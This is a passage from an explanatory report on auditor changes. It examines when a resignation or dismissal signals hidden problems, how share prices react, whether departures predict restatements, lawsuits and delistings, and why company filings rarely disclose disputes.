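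In practice, the outside firm also knows more than the model assumes, since it must question the old auditor before accepting the work. Lei and colleagues compared 1,761 auditor changes from 2003 to 2016 that involved a disagreement with 1,761 similar changes that didn't. New auditors charged more after a disagreement, so they had evidently noticed it. Lei and colleagues also suggest that an auditor that expects a rival to underbid may resign to avoid the expense of bidding. They did find that resignations involved disagreements more often than dismissals did, but that could equally be because auditors fear being sued.

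### Three conditions for an informative exit

The models differ over who acts and why. They suggest that a departure is a useful warning to outsiders when:

1. the side that ends the relationship knows something that outsiders don't;
2. leaving costs that side more when nothing is wrong than when something is;
3. outsiders can tell this exit from a routine one.

The cost in the second condition is net of any benefit from leaving. In the auction, the present auditor makes an average profit of $200,000 on a cheap client and nothing on an expensive one, so it has less to lose if the expensive one goes. If the condition is reversed, a departure can be good news instead, as it was with Teoh's ten companies, where the sound ones had the most to gain by leaving.

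An auditor that resigns usually meets the first condition because it has seen the books, but its knowledge may be narrow. In *Does Mandatory Auditing Reduce Fraud?*, Alexeyeva, Frii and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 very small Swedish companies that had gone bankrupt. Auditor resignations were associated with suspected accounting fraud, but not consistently with tax fraud or other types. The link with accounting fraud was stronger in smaller cities, where the researchers think auditors may know more about their clients' businesses and characters. It was also stronger after 2010, when audits of such companies became voluntary. These were failed private companies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large listed ones.

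A company that dismisses its auditor also has private knowledge, because it knows its own affairs and has heard the auditor's objections. The dismissal may therefore reveal what it expects the next opinion to be. But when an audit firm closes or sells its audit business, neither side is acting on private knowledge of the client.

A resignation often also meets the second condition. Suppose an auditor makes $400,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. Resigning from a sound client would cost the auditor $2 million. If it expects to lose $5 million in lawsuits over an unsound client, resigning leaves it $3 million better off. But a resignation is weaker evidence of a problem if the auditor makes almost nothing from the client or lacks the staff to do the work, because leaving even a sound client would then cost it little. DeFond and colleagues acknowledge that staff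 shortages may explain some resignations in their data, since new rules on auditing internal controls stretched firms' capacity in 2004 and 2005.

A large audit firm can give up one client without much effect on its revenue, but it has more wealth and reputation to lose in a scandal. Lei and colleagues found that the four largest firms were more likely than others to resign when they disagreed with a client. A small firm that gives up its biggest client over a disagreement sacrifices more, so outsiders might reasonably take its departure more seriously.

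Dismissals fit the second condition less well. A sound company may save enough money by changing auditors to offset the cost of the change. A company in trouble may gain a better chance of a clean opinion, but the disclosure rules give it more to lose by dismissing its auditor. If those rules deter some companies from replacing an auditor that has found a problem, a larger share of the remaining dismissals are harmless, and a dismissal alone becomes weaker evidence of trouble.

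The third condition matters because routine auditor changes are so common. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 companies, 100 have a serious hidden problem, so a company picked at random has a 5% chance of having one. The figures below are invented, but they match the overall rate of about one auditor change for every nine companies.

| What outsiders see | Companies with a problem (100) | Companies without one (1,900) | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a problem |
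|---|---|---|---|---|
| A resignation | 20 | 38 | 10 | 34% |
| A dismissal | 12 | 152 | 1.5 | 7% |
| A change, but not who started it | 32 | 190 | 3.2 | 14% |

An auditor's resignation gives investors grounds for serious concern, but investors learn very little from a dismissal. If the filing didn't say which had happened, they would have to apply the 14% figure to both, and it is too low for resignations and too high for dismissals. The SEC's requirement that companies use one of three exact terms therefore helps investors even when the company gives no reason.

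Still, auditors resign for different reasons. Shu (2000), in *Auditor resignations*, found that auditors resigned from clients with greater legal exposure and from clients that no longer suited their practice. The date can help to distinguish these cases. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* treats a change as planned if it came after the audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and as abrupt otherwise. Among changes from 2003 to 2014, abrupt ones were more strongly associated with client risk and were more often resignations. However, a company and auditor that know how investors interpret the timing can sometimes delay the change until after the audit report so that it looks planned.

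An auditor's explanation should help investors tell one kind of departure from another, but only if auditors who leave for different reasons give different explanations. UK law requires a departing auditor to state any circumstances that shareholders or creditors should know about. Dunn and Stewart (1999), in *Resignation or Abdication*, examined 340 resignations and found that almost all of the auditors had stated that there were none. Nearly all of those companies may have been sound, or some auditors may have preferred to leave quietly, but a shareholder reading one of the statements couldn't have known which.

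## Do share prices fall when an auditor resigns or a dispute is disclosed?

Share prices fall on average when an auditor leaves, but usually by less than 1%. The fall is larger when the filing discloses a warning from the auditor or when the company has no new auditor to announce. Researchers disagree most about unexplained resignations, with some finding that these move prices by themselves and others finding no effect.

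### How an event study works

Researchers measure these reactions with event studies. They collect companies that announced the same kind of news, call each announcement date day 0, and add up each company's abnormal returns over a window of a few days. They then average these cumulative abnormal returns and test whether the result could be due to chance.

Studies differ in how they measure the price reaction. Holowczak, Louton and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Market Reactions to Auditor Changes Using Variable Selection Algorithms*, used a window from three days before the filing to three days after. They estimated how each share normally moves with the market from 180 days of earlier trading, leaving a 16-day gap so that early rumours were less likely to distort the estimate. Lerman and Livnat (2008), in *The New Form 8-K Disclosures*, instead subtracted the return on a portfolio of companies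 of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value.

The sample size needed to detect a fall in share prices depends on how much individual shares' returns vary. Across all the kinds of Form 8-K that Lerman and Livnat examined, three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. Dividing this by the square root of the number of companies gives the standard error of the average return. For 100 companies the standard error is 0.73 points, so an average fall of less than about 1.4% could easily be chance. For 1,000 companies the threshold is about 0.5%. Several of the older studies of auditor changes had fewer than 100 companies.

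### How large is the average fall?

Lerman and Livnat's sample included 1,148 filings under Item 4.01 from 2005 and 2006. The average abnormal return was −0.14% around the day the auditor left, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.59% around the day of the filing, which is statistically significant. Most investors apparently learned of the change from the filing. From the day before the departure to the day after the filing, the fall was 0.84%, compared with 2.34% when a company announced that readers could no longer rely on its old accounts.

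We can convert a price fall into a rough change in the probability that investors assign to a hidden accounting problem. If they think such a problem would take 30% off the share price, a fall of 0.59% means they have raised its probability by about two percentage points. That is a small increase, as we would expect when so many auditor changes are routine.

Rises and falls in share prices can also cancel out in an average. Lerman and Livnat point out that the same type of news may be good for some companies and bad for others, so they looked at trading volume and price volatility as well. Around Item 4.01 filings, volume was 21% above normal and volatility was 24% above. Investors therefore seem to learn more from these filings than the small average fall suggests.

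Those figures combine resignations and dismissals. Wells and Loudder studied only resignations, 86 of them from 1988 to 1991, and found that share prices fell when the companies filed their Forms 8-K. Most of the companies hadn't disclosed why the auditor left. In their summary in the American Accounting Association's *Contents of Auditing* (1997), Wells and Loudder suggest that investors may have guessed the auditor knew something bad about the company or its managers.

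Griffin and Lont (2010) used a much larger sample of 2,524 auditor changes from 2001 to 2005. According to the literature survey in *The Impact of the Auditor's Change* (Alhaija, 2017), they found that investors reacted more negatively to resignations than to dismissals. The fall in share price was especially large if the company had already faced securities lawsuits or had a high risk of bankruptcy.

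The British evidence is similar. Dunn, Hillier and Marshall (1999), in *The market reaction to auditor resignations*, found that prices fell on the date of the resignation letter, even though very few of the auditors said there was anything shareholders should know. The size of the reaction was related to the size of the audit firm. Dunn and colleagues argue that giving up a listed client is costly for an audit firm, which would explain why investors take a resignation seriously even when the letter raises no concerns.

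Individual companies' share prices can fall much further than any of these averages. The server maker Super Micro Computer lost nearly a third of its market value on the day it disclosed Ernst & Young's resignation, according to Shanthi M's *Super Micro Stock Loses Nearly A Third Of Its Market Cap*.

### Resignations with and without a stated problem

Share prices fall most clearly when the company discloses a reportable event, one of the four warnings on the SEC's list. Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan (2003), in *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events*, examined 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996, of which 118 came with such a warning. For those 118 companies, the average abnormal return was −2.75% over three days and −5.53% over seven. If a hidden problem would cut the share price by 30%, as assumed earlier, the seven-day fall implies that investors raised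 the probability they assign to such a problem by about 18 percentage points.

The result held when Whisenant and colleagues controlled for whether the filing also reported a resignation or a disagreement. They found that warnings about reliability, meaning that the auditor doubted management's statements or the accounts, affected prices more than warnings about weak internal controls. This makes sense, since a company can repair a weak control, but if its managers have misled the auditor, investors have reason to doubt every number that depended on what those managers said.

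However, the 5.53% fall mostly reflects what the auditor had warned of, rather than the departure itself. An investor who learns that an auditor can't rely on management would presumably want to sell even if the auditor had stayed. The departure matters because it forces the company to publish the warning.

In *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?*, Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues (2005) studied 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. Share prices fell in the roughly one in four cases where the company disclosed a disagreement over accounting or a dispute over whether its internal controls were adequate. The researchers found no effect in the rest, where nobody had given an explanation, and concluded that a resignation is not informative by itself.

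Beneish and colleagues also found that when the media reported an unexplained resignation, share prices rose at the auditor's other clients in the same industry that were also performing poorly. They think audit firms periodically review their riskiest clients and drop some of them, so investors gain confidence in a weak company when its auditor keeps it after dropping a similar one.

This second finding is hard to reconcile with the first. Suppose investors know that an auditor shared by twenty equally valuable weak companies will drop the worst one. The auditor's choice then shows only which company is worst and adds nothing to the group's total value, so if the nineteen survivors each gain 0.2%, the dropped company should lose about 3.8%. Beneish and colleagues found the gain but not the loss. The dropped companies' prices may have fallen before the announcement, the news may have improved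 investors' opinion of the auditor's screening in general, or the sample may have been too small to detect the loss.

Shu reached a different conclusion about how resignations affect share prices. The study linked resignations to clients' litigation risk and to poor matches between client and audit firm, which seemed to come mainly from changes at the audit firm. After a resignation, clients were more likely to hire a small audit firm if their litigation risk had risen or they had been a poor match for a large one.

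Shu found that prices fell after resignations and that the size of the fall depended on the client's litigation risk. This finding conflicts less with Beneish and colleagues' results than it seems to. If share prices had fallen 8% at the 27 of their 109 companies where the resignation was explained, and hadn't moved at the other 82, the average fall would still have been 2%. A researcher who studied the whole group would conclude that prices fall after resignations, while one who divided it would conclude that they fall only after explained ones.

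The two studies still differ about why some resignations lower prices and others don't. Shu's results suggest that investors judge a resignation by what they already know about the company, such as whether its business attracts lawsuits. They could do this even when the filing gives no explanation. If they do, some of the unexplained resignations should have lowered prices too, though these would be hard to see among the many harmless ones. With 82 companies and the standard deviation given above, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way, so a true average fall of 1% among the unexplained resignations could easily have gone unnoticed.

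More recently, Holowczak and colleagues reran the statistical models from four earlier studies on 1,133 auditor changes from 2001 to 2018. When they held the disclosed problems constant, returns were 0.34 points higher after a resignation than after a dismissal, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the standard error, a resignation is unlikely to have lowered prices by more than about 1.2 points beyond the effect of a dismissal with the same disclosures. This favours Beneish and colleagues, but it doesn't show that investors ignore resignations, because some of the bad news in a resignation is in the disclosures that the model holds constant.

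Their result for disagreements is much less informative. The estimate was a fall of 1.5%, with a margin of error of more than five percentage points, so it is compatible with no effect or with a fall of 6%. Few companies disclose a disagreement, and even a sample of this size may contain too few to show whether prices fall. The four earlier models explained at most 1% of the variation in returns. Holowczak and colleagues then let an algorithm choose the variables, which raised the figure to about 5%, but the algorithm did not include resignations.

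### When the company has no successor

Lynch (2008) compared companies that reported the departure and the new auditor in one filing with companies that had no successor yet and so had to file twice. Prices fell only when the company announced the departure alone. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018) reports the returns on the day of the first filing:

| What the company announced | Average abnormal return |
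|---|---|
| A departure without a successor, all cases | −2.28% |
| The auditor resigned | −2.86% |
| The auditor declined to stand for reappointment | −2.04% |
| The company dismissed the auditor | −1.06% |
| A departure and a successor in one filing | No significant reaction |

Companies without a successor may lose value for two reasons. The missing auditor is a practical problem, because the company can't file audited accounts until it finds another one. It is also a clue that something went wrong, since a company that had planned the change would normally have lined up a replacement. If the practical problem were the main reason, the price should recover when the company announces a new auditor. Lynch found only a slight recovery, so investors had probably drawn a lasting conclusion about the company. (Whether they were right to see such filings as a sign of a hidden dispute is a separate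 matter.)

Within this group, prices fell by 1.8 points more after a resignation than after a dismissal. But they also fell after dismissals, which shows that investors don't rely only on whether the change is labelled a resignation or a dismissal. A company that dismisses its auditor to pre-empt a resignation is quite likely to have no replacement ready.

The timing of the change also matters. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* (Kim, Mande and Son, 2023) examined changes from 2003 to 2017 that came after the fiscal year had ended but before the auditor had signed its report, about 10% of all changes. Abnormal returns were more negative for these than for changes earlier in the year, even though the companies reported fewer adverse events in their Forms 8-K. Investors evidently reacted to something other than the events reported, and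 the timing is an obvious candidate. But the companies were also riskier to begin with, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*, which separates abrupt changes from planned ones, likewise found that investors regard abrupt changes as riskier.

Alhaija's own study of the Amman Stock Exchange in Jordan supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence. Over three days, prices fell by an average of 2.8% when an auditor left mid-term and rose by 0.8% when the change happened at the usual time. The text reports 119 mid-term changes, but a breakdown of the same sample shows only 45, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

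### Do investors react to the stated reason?

If the wording of a filing matters, an auditor change with a disclosed disagreement should lower the share price more than one without. The early evidence was mixed. Fried and Schiff (1981) set out to assess the SEC's 1978 rules, which required companies to describe any disagreements from the previous 18 months. They compared companies that had changed auditor with matched companies that hadn't. Prices fell around the change, but the results did not support requiring companies to describe disagreements. According to Alhaija's survey, the 48 companies in the sample had changed auditor between 1972 and 1975, before the final rules existed, so the study could test the idea behind the rules but not their effect in practice.

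Smith and Nichols studied 27 companies with disclosed disagreements from the 1970s and, according to Alhaija's summary, found that investors reacted negatively. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the cases are directly relevant.

Experiments avoid the noise of the stock market because the researcher can change one fact and hold the rest constant. In *Does information about auditor switches affect investing decisions?* (Schneider, 2015), participants read about a company, rated the risk of investing in it and divided $10,000 between its shares and a money-market account. The five versions of the questionnaire differed in whether the company had changed auditor, who had ended the relationship and what reason was given. People who read about a change rated the company as riskier and invested marginally less. Whether the auditor had resigned or been dismissed made no significant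 difference, and a disclosed disagreement had no effect.

Schneider (2013), in *The Effect of Auditor Dismissals and Resignations on Commercial Lending Decisions*, had used a similar design with 85 commercial loan officers. They rated the risk of giving a company a line of credit and estimated the probability that they would grant it. The change of auditor had no significant effect on either judgment, nor did the stated reason or whether the auditor had resigned or been dismissed.

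These results suggest that people may not know how to interpret a disclosed disagreement. Under the SEC's rules, disagreements include disputes that the auditor won, so a reader may reasonably conclude that the accounts are now correct. But the experiments can't rule out a moderate effect. With 85 loan officers split among five versions, each version had only about 17 readers. A loan officer can also ask the applicant for an explanation before lending, which a shareholder usually can't do.

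Traders set share prices, and they may read filings more closely than the average participant in an experiment. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found a negative reaction to reportable events in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. They think investors had come to use the specific reasons for a resignation instead of assuming it was bad news. Together with Whisenant and colleagues' results from the 1990s, this is fairly good evidence that investors respond to a serious warning, but the evidence that they respond to a disclosed disagreement is much weaker.

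### Prices that have already fallen

Most event studies cover only a few days. Choi and colleagues used a longer window and found that prices began to fall 60 days before the company announced the resignation and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards. They suggest that short windows are one reason earlier studies got mixed results. Whisenant and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, since the seven-day fall was twice the three-day fall.

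The decline before the announcement could mean that the news leaked, or that the company was already doing badly and the auditor left for the same reason investors did. The fall may even have contributed to the resignation, because auditors know that shareholders who have lost money are more likely to sue. Counting the decline as part of the reaction would overstate the resignation's effect if investors were responding to news they already had, but leaving it out would understate the effect if insiders or well-informed traders had acted early.

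The decline afterwards is harder to explain, because in an efficient market the price should adjust at once. Investors may have been slow to understand the filing, or the companies may have gone on to report more bad news. Lerman and Livnat found no significant drift in the 30 days after filings about auditor changes (their estimate was −0.68%), but their sample included dismissals as well as resignations.

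How investors interpret a change of auditor also depends on the company's condition beforehand. *The information content of auditor switches*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, sorted companies by whether their finances were improving and whether their last audit opinion had been qualified. When a company with improving finances changed auditor, its share price rose if the opinion had been qualified and did not react if it had been clean. If a company's finances were deteriorating, its share price fell whichever opinion it had received. These results are close to the predictions of Teoh's model, in which a sound company may leave an auditor that has judged it too harshly.

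Whether investors treat a change of auditor as good or bad news may also depend on whether there have been recent corporate scandals. Bustos, Aninat and Riutort (2025) compared announcements by companies in Chile that they would change their audit firm with announcements that they would keep it. Investors seemed to care more about the cost of a change and the loss of the old firm's knowledge when there were no scandals, and more about a new auditor's independence during a period of scandals.

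### Other news and missing companies

A price change around a filing may have nothing to do with the auditor. Lerman and Livnat counted 1,492 filings that dealt only with auditor changes or unreliable past accounts, and 348 of these came within one business day of a quarterly or annual report. If a company announces poor results and a new auditor in the same week, the price change over those days reflects both. Lerman and Livnat got similar results when they left out filings made that close to a report, but they checked this for all Forms 8-K together, not for auditor changes separately.

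The samples also leave out many small companies, where the GAO's survey found that resignations are much more common. Researchers need regular share prices and detailed accounts, which small companies often lack. Schwartz and Soo (1996) had 3,708 companies that had changed auditor but share prices for only 299 of them, according to Alhaija. Holowczak and colleagues started with 6,942 changes and could use only 1,133.

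The missing companies could make the true average larger or smaller. Outsiders know less about a small company, so they should learn more from its auditor's resignation. But small companies also lose their auditors for harmless reasons, such as when an audit firm no longer wants clients of their size. According to Alhaija's summary, a study by Weiss and Kalbers of 2,237 auditor changes from 2000 to 2007 found a negative reaction overall but a positive one among companies small enough to qualify for later filing deadlines.

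## Do auditor departures predict restatements, lawsuits and delistings?

A fall in the share price when an auditor leaves shows that investors expect trouble. Companies that change auditors are in fact about three times as likely as others to announce a serious restatement within a year, though more than nine in ten don't. Lawsuits, control problems and delistings are also more common after resignations. It is less clear whether auditors foresee this trouble or leave companies that already look risky to everyone.

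### How often a restatement follows a change

From 2005 to 2024, about 3% of public companies announced a Big R restatement in an average year, according to PCAOB staff. Of those companies, 29% had changed auditors in the year before the announcement. Across all companies, an average of 11% changed auditors each year, with a range of 8% to 13%.

An investor who has just read about a change of auditor needs to know what share of companies that change auditors go on to restate. Among 10,000 typical companies, 1,100 change auditors and about 300 restate. Of those 300, 29%, or 87, changed auditors first, so about 8% of the companies that change auditors (87 of 1,100) later restate.

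| | Changed auditor | Kept auditor | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big R restatement | 87 | 213 | 300 |
| No Big R restatement | 1,013 | 8,687 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| Share that restate | 7.9% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Of the companies that restated, 29% had changed auditors, compared with 10.4% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The probability of a restatement is therefore about 8% after a change of auditor and 2.4% without one.

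These results are approximate. "About 3%" could mean 2.5% to 3.5%, which would put the probability after a change between 6.6% and 9.2%. The time windows also match only roughly, because the staff looked back one year from each restatement but counted changes among all companies by year. Most importantly, the figures combine resignations with dismissals.

### Errors that a new auditor finds

Restatements correct only errors that somebody has found. If two companies have the same mistake in last year's accounts, the one that hires a new auditor is probably more likely to discover it. Part of the gap between 8% and 2.4% may therefore exist because new auditors find more errors, not because the accounting was worse.

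*Re-doing the audit* (Cho, Lennox and Li, 2024) examines 5,299 auditor changes from 2005 to 2022. In 14.1% of them, the new auditor re-audited all of the previous year's accounts, which the old auditor had already approved. Companies later restated that year's accounts in 13.8% of changes with a re-audit and 6.0% of those without. After controlling for company size, losses and other characteristics, the odds of a restatement were about 3.2 times as high with a re-audit.

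Cho and colleagues don't claim that re-audits caused the whole difference, because new auditors choose which accounts to check again. They re-audited more often when the old auditor had lost its PCAOB registration or the SEC had barred it from auditing public companies, and when past movements of clients between the two firms' offices suggested they could win other clients from it. A restatement after a change may therefore reflect the old auditor, or a competitor's motives, as much as the client.

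### Do resignations predict more trouble than dismissals?

In the same study, auditors had resigned in 21.3% of the cases. Cho and colleagues grouped these resignations with a few rarer signs of trouble at the client, such as a disagreement or an illegal act, but resignations made up about 95% of the group. The odds of a later restatement were 12% higher for this group than for other auditor changes, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from 14% lower to 46% higher. Without any controls, the reported correlation implies restatement rates of roughly 8% for this group and 7% for other changes.

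So resignations seem to predict these restatements little better than dismissals do. This may be because the study covered only the last accounts the old auditor had approved. An auditor that resigns in October over this year's figures may have been right to approve last year's. If its successor insists that this year's figures be corrected before they are published, the company will have nothing to restate.

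Other outcomes more strongly support the idea that a resignation is a warning. Ghosh and Tang (2015), in *Auditor resignation and risk factors*, followed companies for three years after their auditors resigned. These companies were more likely to face class-action lawsuits, have internal control problems and lose their listing on a national stock exchange. These outcomes correspond to three risks an auditor takes with a client: being sued, approving accounts that are materially wrong, and having the client's business fail.

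The timing of a departure also has some predictive value. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* reports that companies were more likely to have control weaknesses and be delisted in the year after an abrupt auditor change than after a planned one, and that their operating performance was worse. Kim and colleagues found that companies that switched auditors during their annual audit were more likely to announce a restatement in the new auditor's first year and to receive an audit opinion expressing doubt about their survival.

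Both of these studies sorted departures by date, which avoids relying on the company's choice between "resigned" and "dismissed". *Auditor Resignations, Litigation Risk and Litigation Experience* (Scholz, 2003) found that resignations and dismissals looked similar in the computer industry from 1988 to 1995, and suggested that some dismissals were really resignations. Such mislabelling would make resignations look less informative than they are. For example, if trouble follows 20% of true resignations and 7% of true dismissals, but one in five recorded dismissals is really a resignation, the recorded rate for dismissals will be 9.6%, and the gap will appear to be 10.4 percentage points instead of 13. The reasons companies give for dismissals don't help much in forecasting restatements either, according to *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study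 shows* (Roddel, 2021).

Companies at high risk of a share-price crash also lose their auditors in different ways. In *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes*, a Purdue University doctoral dissertation, Lee found that the four largest audit firms tended to resign from these clients. But these companies were also more likely to dismiss one of those four firms than a smaller one. After a crash, the auditor's size no longer mattered. An investor who watched only for resignations would have missed the companies that dismissed a large auditor before a crash.

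### Which came first?

A restatement can cause an auditor to leave, so a link between the two doesn't show that departures predict restatements. Huang and Scholz (2012), in *Evidence on the Association between Financial Restatements and Auditor Resignations*, estimated that a restatement greatly increases the odds of a resignation. The increase seemed to come mainly from serious restatements, such as those involving fraud or turning a reported profit into a loss. Auditors apparently take these as a sign that the client is riskier than they had thought.

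Companies also have a reason to replace their auditors after a restatement, since the old firm approved the faulty accounts. *Do Financial Restatements Lead to Auditor Changes?* found that auditor changes were more likely after restatements, especially when the restatement was severe and the company was well governed. The study attributes this to companies wanting to improve the audit and repair their reputations. Such a change may mean that the next set of accounts will be more reliable.

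Researchers can easily overstate how well auditor departures predict restatements if they ignore which came first. In 17.3% of the changes that Cho and colleagues studied, the company had announced a restatement in the year before it hired the new auditor. Only 7.1% restated the old auditor's last accounts after the hiring. The combined rate could be as high as 24%, but investors would already have known about most of those restatements when the new auditor was hired.

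Even when the public learns of the departure before the restatement, the company may already have known about the error. Suppose a finance director finds a serious mistake in March, the auditor resigns because of it in April, and the company announces a restatement in May. The PCAOB would count this as a restatement after a change of auditor, and an investor who sold in April would have benefited from the warning. But the auditor didn't foresee the problem, because it already knew about the mistake when it resigned.

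A resignation can also help cause later trouble. A company without an auditor can't file audited accounts, and a stock exchange may delist a company that stops filing. If the share price falls on the news, shareholders have losses to sue over. A new auditor may report control weaknesses that the old one overlooked. All three outcomes in Ghosh and Tang's study could therefore be more common after resignations even if the auditors left only because they were short of staff.

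### Private knowledge or visible risk?

Auditors might resign because of what they have seen in the books, or because they avoid companies with heavy losses and volatile share prices. Both explanations predict that resignations will come before lawsuits and delistings, but outsiders learn something from a resignation that they couldn't have worked out from public information only if the first is true.

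An example shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose 1,000 companies look risky and each have a 10% chance of a lawsuit, while 9,000 look stable and each have a 1% chance. Auditors with no private knowledge resign from 10% of the risky companies and 1% of the stable ones, choosing at random within each group.

Suppose 190 of 10,000 companies lose their auditors, and 100 of those are risky and 90 are stable. The expected number of lawsuits is 10 among the risky companies and 0.9 among the stable ones, for a total of 10.9, or 5.7% of the 190. Among the other 9,810 companies, the expected number is 90 for the risky companies and 89.1 for the stable ones, for a total of 179.1, or 1.8%.

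Lawsuits are three times as common after a resignation, even though the auditors knew nothing that investors didn't. An investor who already knew which companies were risky would learn nothing more from the resignations.

There is good evidence that auditors respond to visible risk. *Litigation Risk and Auditor Resignations* (Krishnan and Krishnan, 1997) compared companies whose auditors had resigned with two groups that had dismissed theirs, one matched by industry and year and the other by year alone. The companies in the resignation group differed in financial distress, volatility of abnormal returns and the audit opinions they had received, among other things. The study also used an earlier model for predicting lawsuits to combine such characteristics into an estimate of litigation risk. The higher the estimate, the more likely the auditor was to have resigned rather than been dismissed.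 An outsider with the same model and data could have calculated much of this risk.

*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* covered 3,186 auditor changes from 2000 to 2016, including 724 resignations. It scored each company's accounts with two standard formulas, one designed to detect manipulated earnings and the other to predict bankruptcy. Resignations were associated with bad scores for the year before only if the company had no new auditor to announce. The scores came from published accounts, so the result shows that those accounts already looked bad, not that the auditors had discovered fraud. The manipulation formula also flagged more than half of the companies in the full sample, which makes it rather indiscriminate.

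Public characteristics can also explain why restatements and resignations tend to occur at the same companies. DeFond and colleagues found that companies with conservative accounting lost their auditors less often and had fewer restatements, and that their auditors faced fewer lawsuits. Researchers who left out this characteristic might credit auditors with foresight when the auditors had only noticed a client's accounting style.

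*Earnings volatility and auditor risk assessments* (Bryan and Mason, 2020) found more resignations at companies with volatile earnings. The link was stronger for auditors that didn't specialise in the client's industry or hadn't worked with the client for long. Perhaps auditors rely more on visible signs of risk when they know less about a client. If so, investors should take a resignation by a long-serving specialist more seriously. But specialists may also be better at auditing volatile businesses, and so have less reason to leave.

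Some resignations have more to do with the auditor's position than with the client's accounts. Temple University's *Auditors More Likely to Resign from Influential Clients* describes research in which small audit offices, and those lacking specific expertise, were especially likely to leave clients that had a lot of influence over them. Small offices are less able to protect their independence with measures such as peer reviews. Such a resignation is costly for a small firm but not necessarily a strong warning about the accounts, because the firm may have mainly doubted its ability to stand up to the client.

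Statistical controls can remove the effect of risks that researchers have measured well. Any remaining difference may come from the auditor's private knowledge, from public information that the data missed, such as a newspaper investigation, or from the harm done by the resignation itself. Ghosh and Tang acknowledge that measures taken before a resignation contain errors and are unlikely to capture what the auditor privately knew, so they looked at the following years, when that knowledge should have become public. This is reasonable, but visible risks also lead to lawsuits and delistings in those years, so the results are consistent with private knowledge but don't isolate its effect.

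### A check on small Swedish companies

The study of bankrupt Swedish companies by Alexeyeva and colleagues is a stronger test because it controls for facts about the directors that most investors never see. The data covered directors' taxable income, criminal convictions and earlier bankruptcies, and whether the authorities suspected anyone of acting as a front for the real manager. The main sample was 6,271 companies small enough not to need an audit.

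The authorities came to suspect a director of accounting fraud in 38.3% of companies whose auditor had left in the two years before bankruptcy, compared with 22.5% of the rest. The controls explained very little of this difference of 15.8 percentage points, which was still between 14.2 and 15.5 points after adjustment, depending on the model. The likelihood ratio was about 2. For departures two to four years before bankruptcy, the rates of suspicion, this time in the last two years before bankruptcy, were 24.8% and 9.3%, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.

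These results are better evidence that auditors have private knowledge of their clients than most of the American findings. The difference was also about 20 points in smaller cities, where auditors may know their clients better, but only about 9 in the three largest urban areas.

The link may have other explanations. Swedish law requires auditors to report certain suspected crimes, so some investigations may have begun with the auditor's own report. Accounting fraud in Sweden also includes neglecting the books, even unintentionally. A company that runs out of money may stop paying its bookkeeper and its auditor, and could then have poor records and no auditor even though nobody foresaw a fraud. The study's "resignations" also include some engagements that the company ended. Convictions were about 70% to 80% more likely after a departure, however, so the link doesn't depend only on unproven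 suspicions.

After audits became voluntary, the share of companies whose auditor left in the two years before bankruptcy fell from 21.4% to 8.8%. If the drop was mostly in routine departures, that would help explain why the remaining ones were more strongly associated with accounting fraud, although companies that chose to keep an auditor may also have differed in other ways.

### What one resignation tells an outsider

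If an investor knows only that a US public company's auditor has resigned, a rough estimate of the probability of a Big R restatement within a year is 7% to 10%, compared with 2.4% for a company that keeps its auditor. The estimate starts from the PCAOB figures, which put the probability at about 8% after any change of auditor. It then adjusts for resignations, which are about one in five changes, using Cho and colleagues' margin of error, which includes odds somewhat lower or higher after a resignation than after a dismissal. The estimate is rough because Cho and colleagues did not limit their count to Big R restatements or to a single year.

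The investor should also raise their estimate of the probability of a class action, a control problem or a delisting over the next three years. The Swedish figures are a poor guide to the size of that increase, because those companies were tiny and had already failed.

How much a departure should raise an investor's estimate of risk also depends on what the investor already knows about the company. If it has volatile earnings, heavy debts and a recent restatement, the estimate already includes some of the increase, and adding all of it would count the same risks twice. A departure is more worrying if it is abrupt rather than at the usual time, or if the auditor resigns and the company has no new auditor.

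After an auditor resigns, the choice of successor provides more evidence about the company. Catanach, Irving and colleagues (2011), in *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, found that the largest audit firms were more selective than smaller ones about taking on these clients. Companies that ended up with a smaller firm had weaker finances in the long run, survived for less time and had a higher proportion of bad outcomes. The large firms may have used information that outsiders lacked to choose safer clients, or they may have preferred companies with healthier published accounts. In either case, investors can worry somewhat less about a resignation if a large firm agrees to take over.

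## Why do company filings so rarely report a dispute?

Most companies that change auditors give no reason, and few report a disagreement. The SEC's rules let a company withhold its reason but require it to disclose disagreements and any of the four reportable events. Later restatements suggest that many companies omit these anyway, or settle their differences with the auditor in ways the rules don't cover.

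### How little the filings say

Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote their shares, found that companies gave no reason for 59% of auditor changes in 2004, 72% in 2005 and about three-quarters in 2006. The Council of Institutional Investors (2008), an association of pension funds, quoted these figures in a petition to the SEC. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007), more than 1,000 of the 1,322 companies that changed auditors in 2006 gave no reason.

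Most of these companies probably had nothing to hide. Fusco points out that the rules require only negative disclosures about a change, so a company that hired an auditor with more experience in its industry doesn't have to say so. But this means investors can't tell that company from one that dismissed its auditor during a dispute.

The required parts of the filing are often no more helpful. Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh read a small sample of Forms 8-K for *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?* and found boilerplate wording and a "check-the-box approach" to Item 304. Several of the auditor changes followed serious control weaknesses or doubts about the company's survival, and many companies were less than forthright in describing them.

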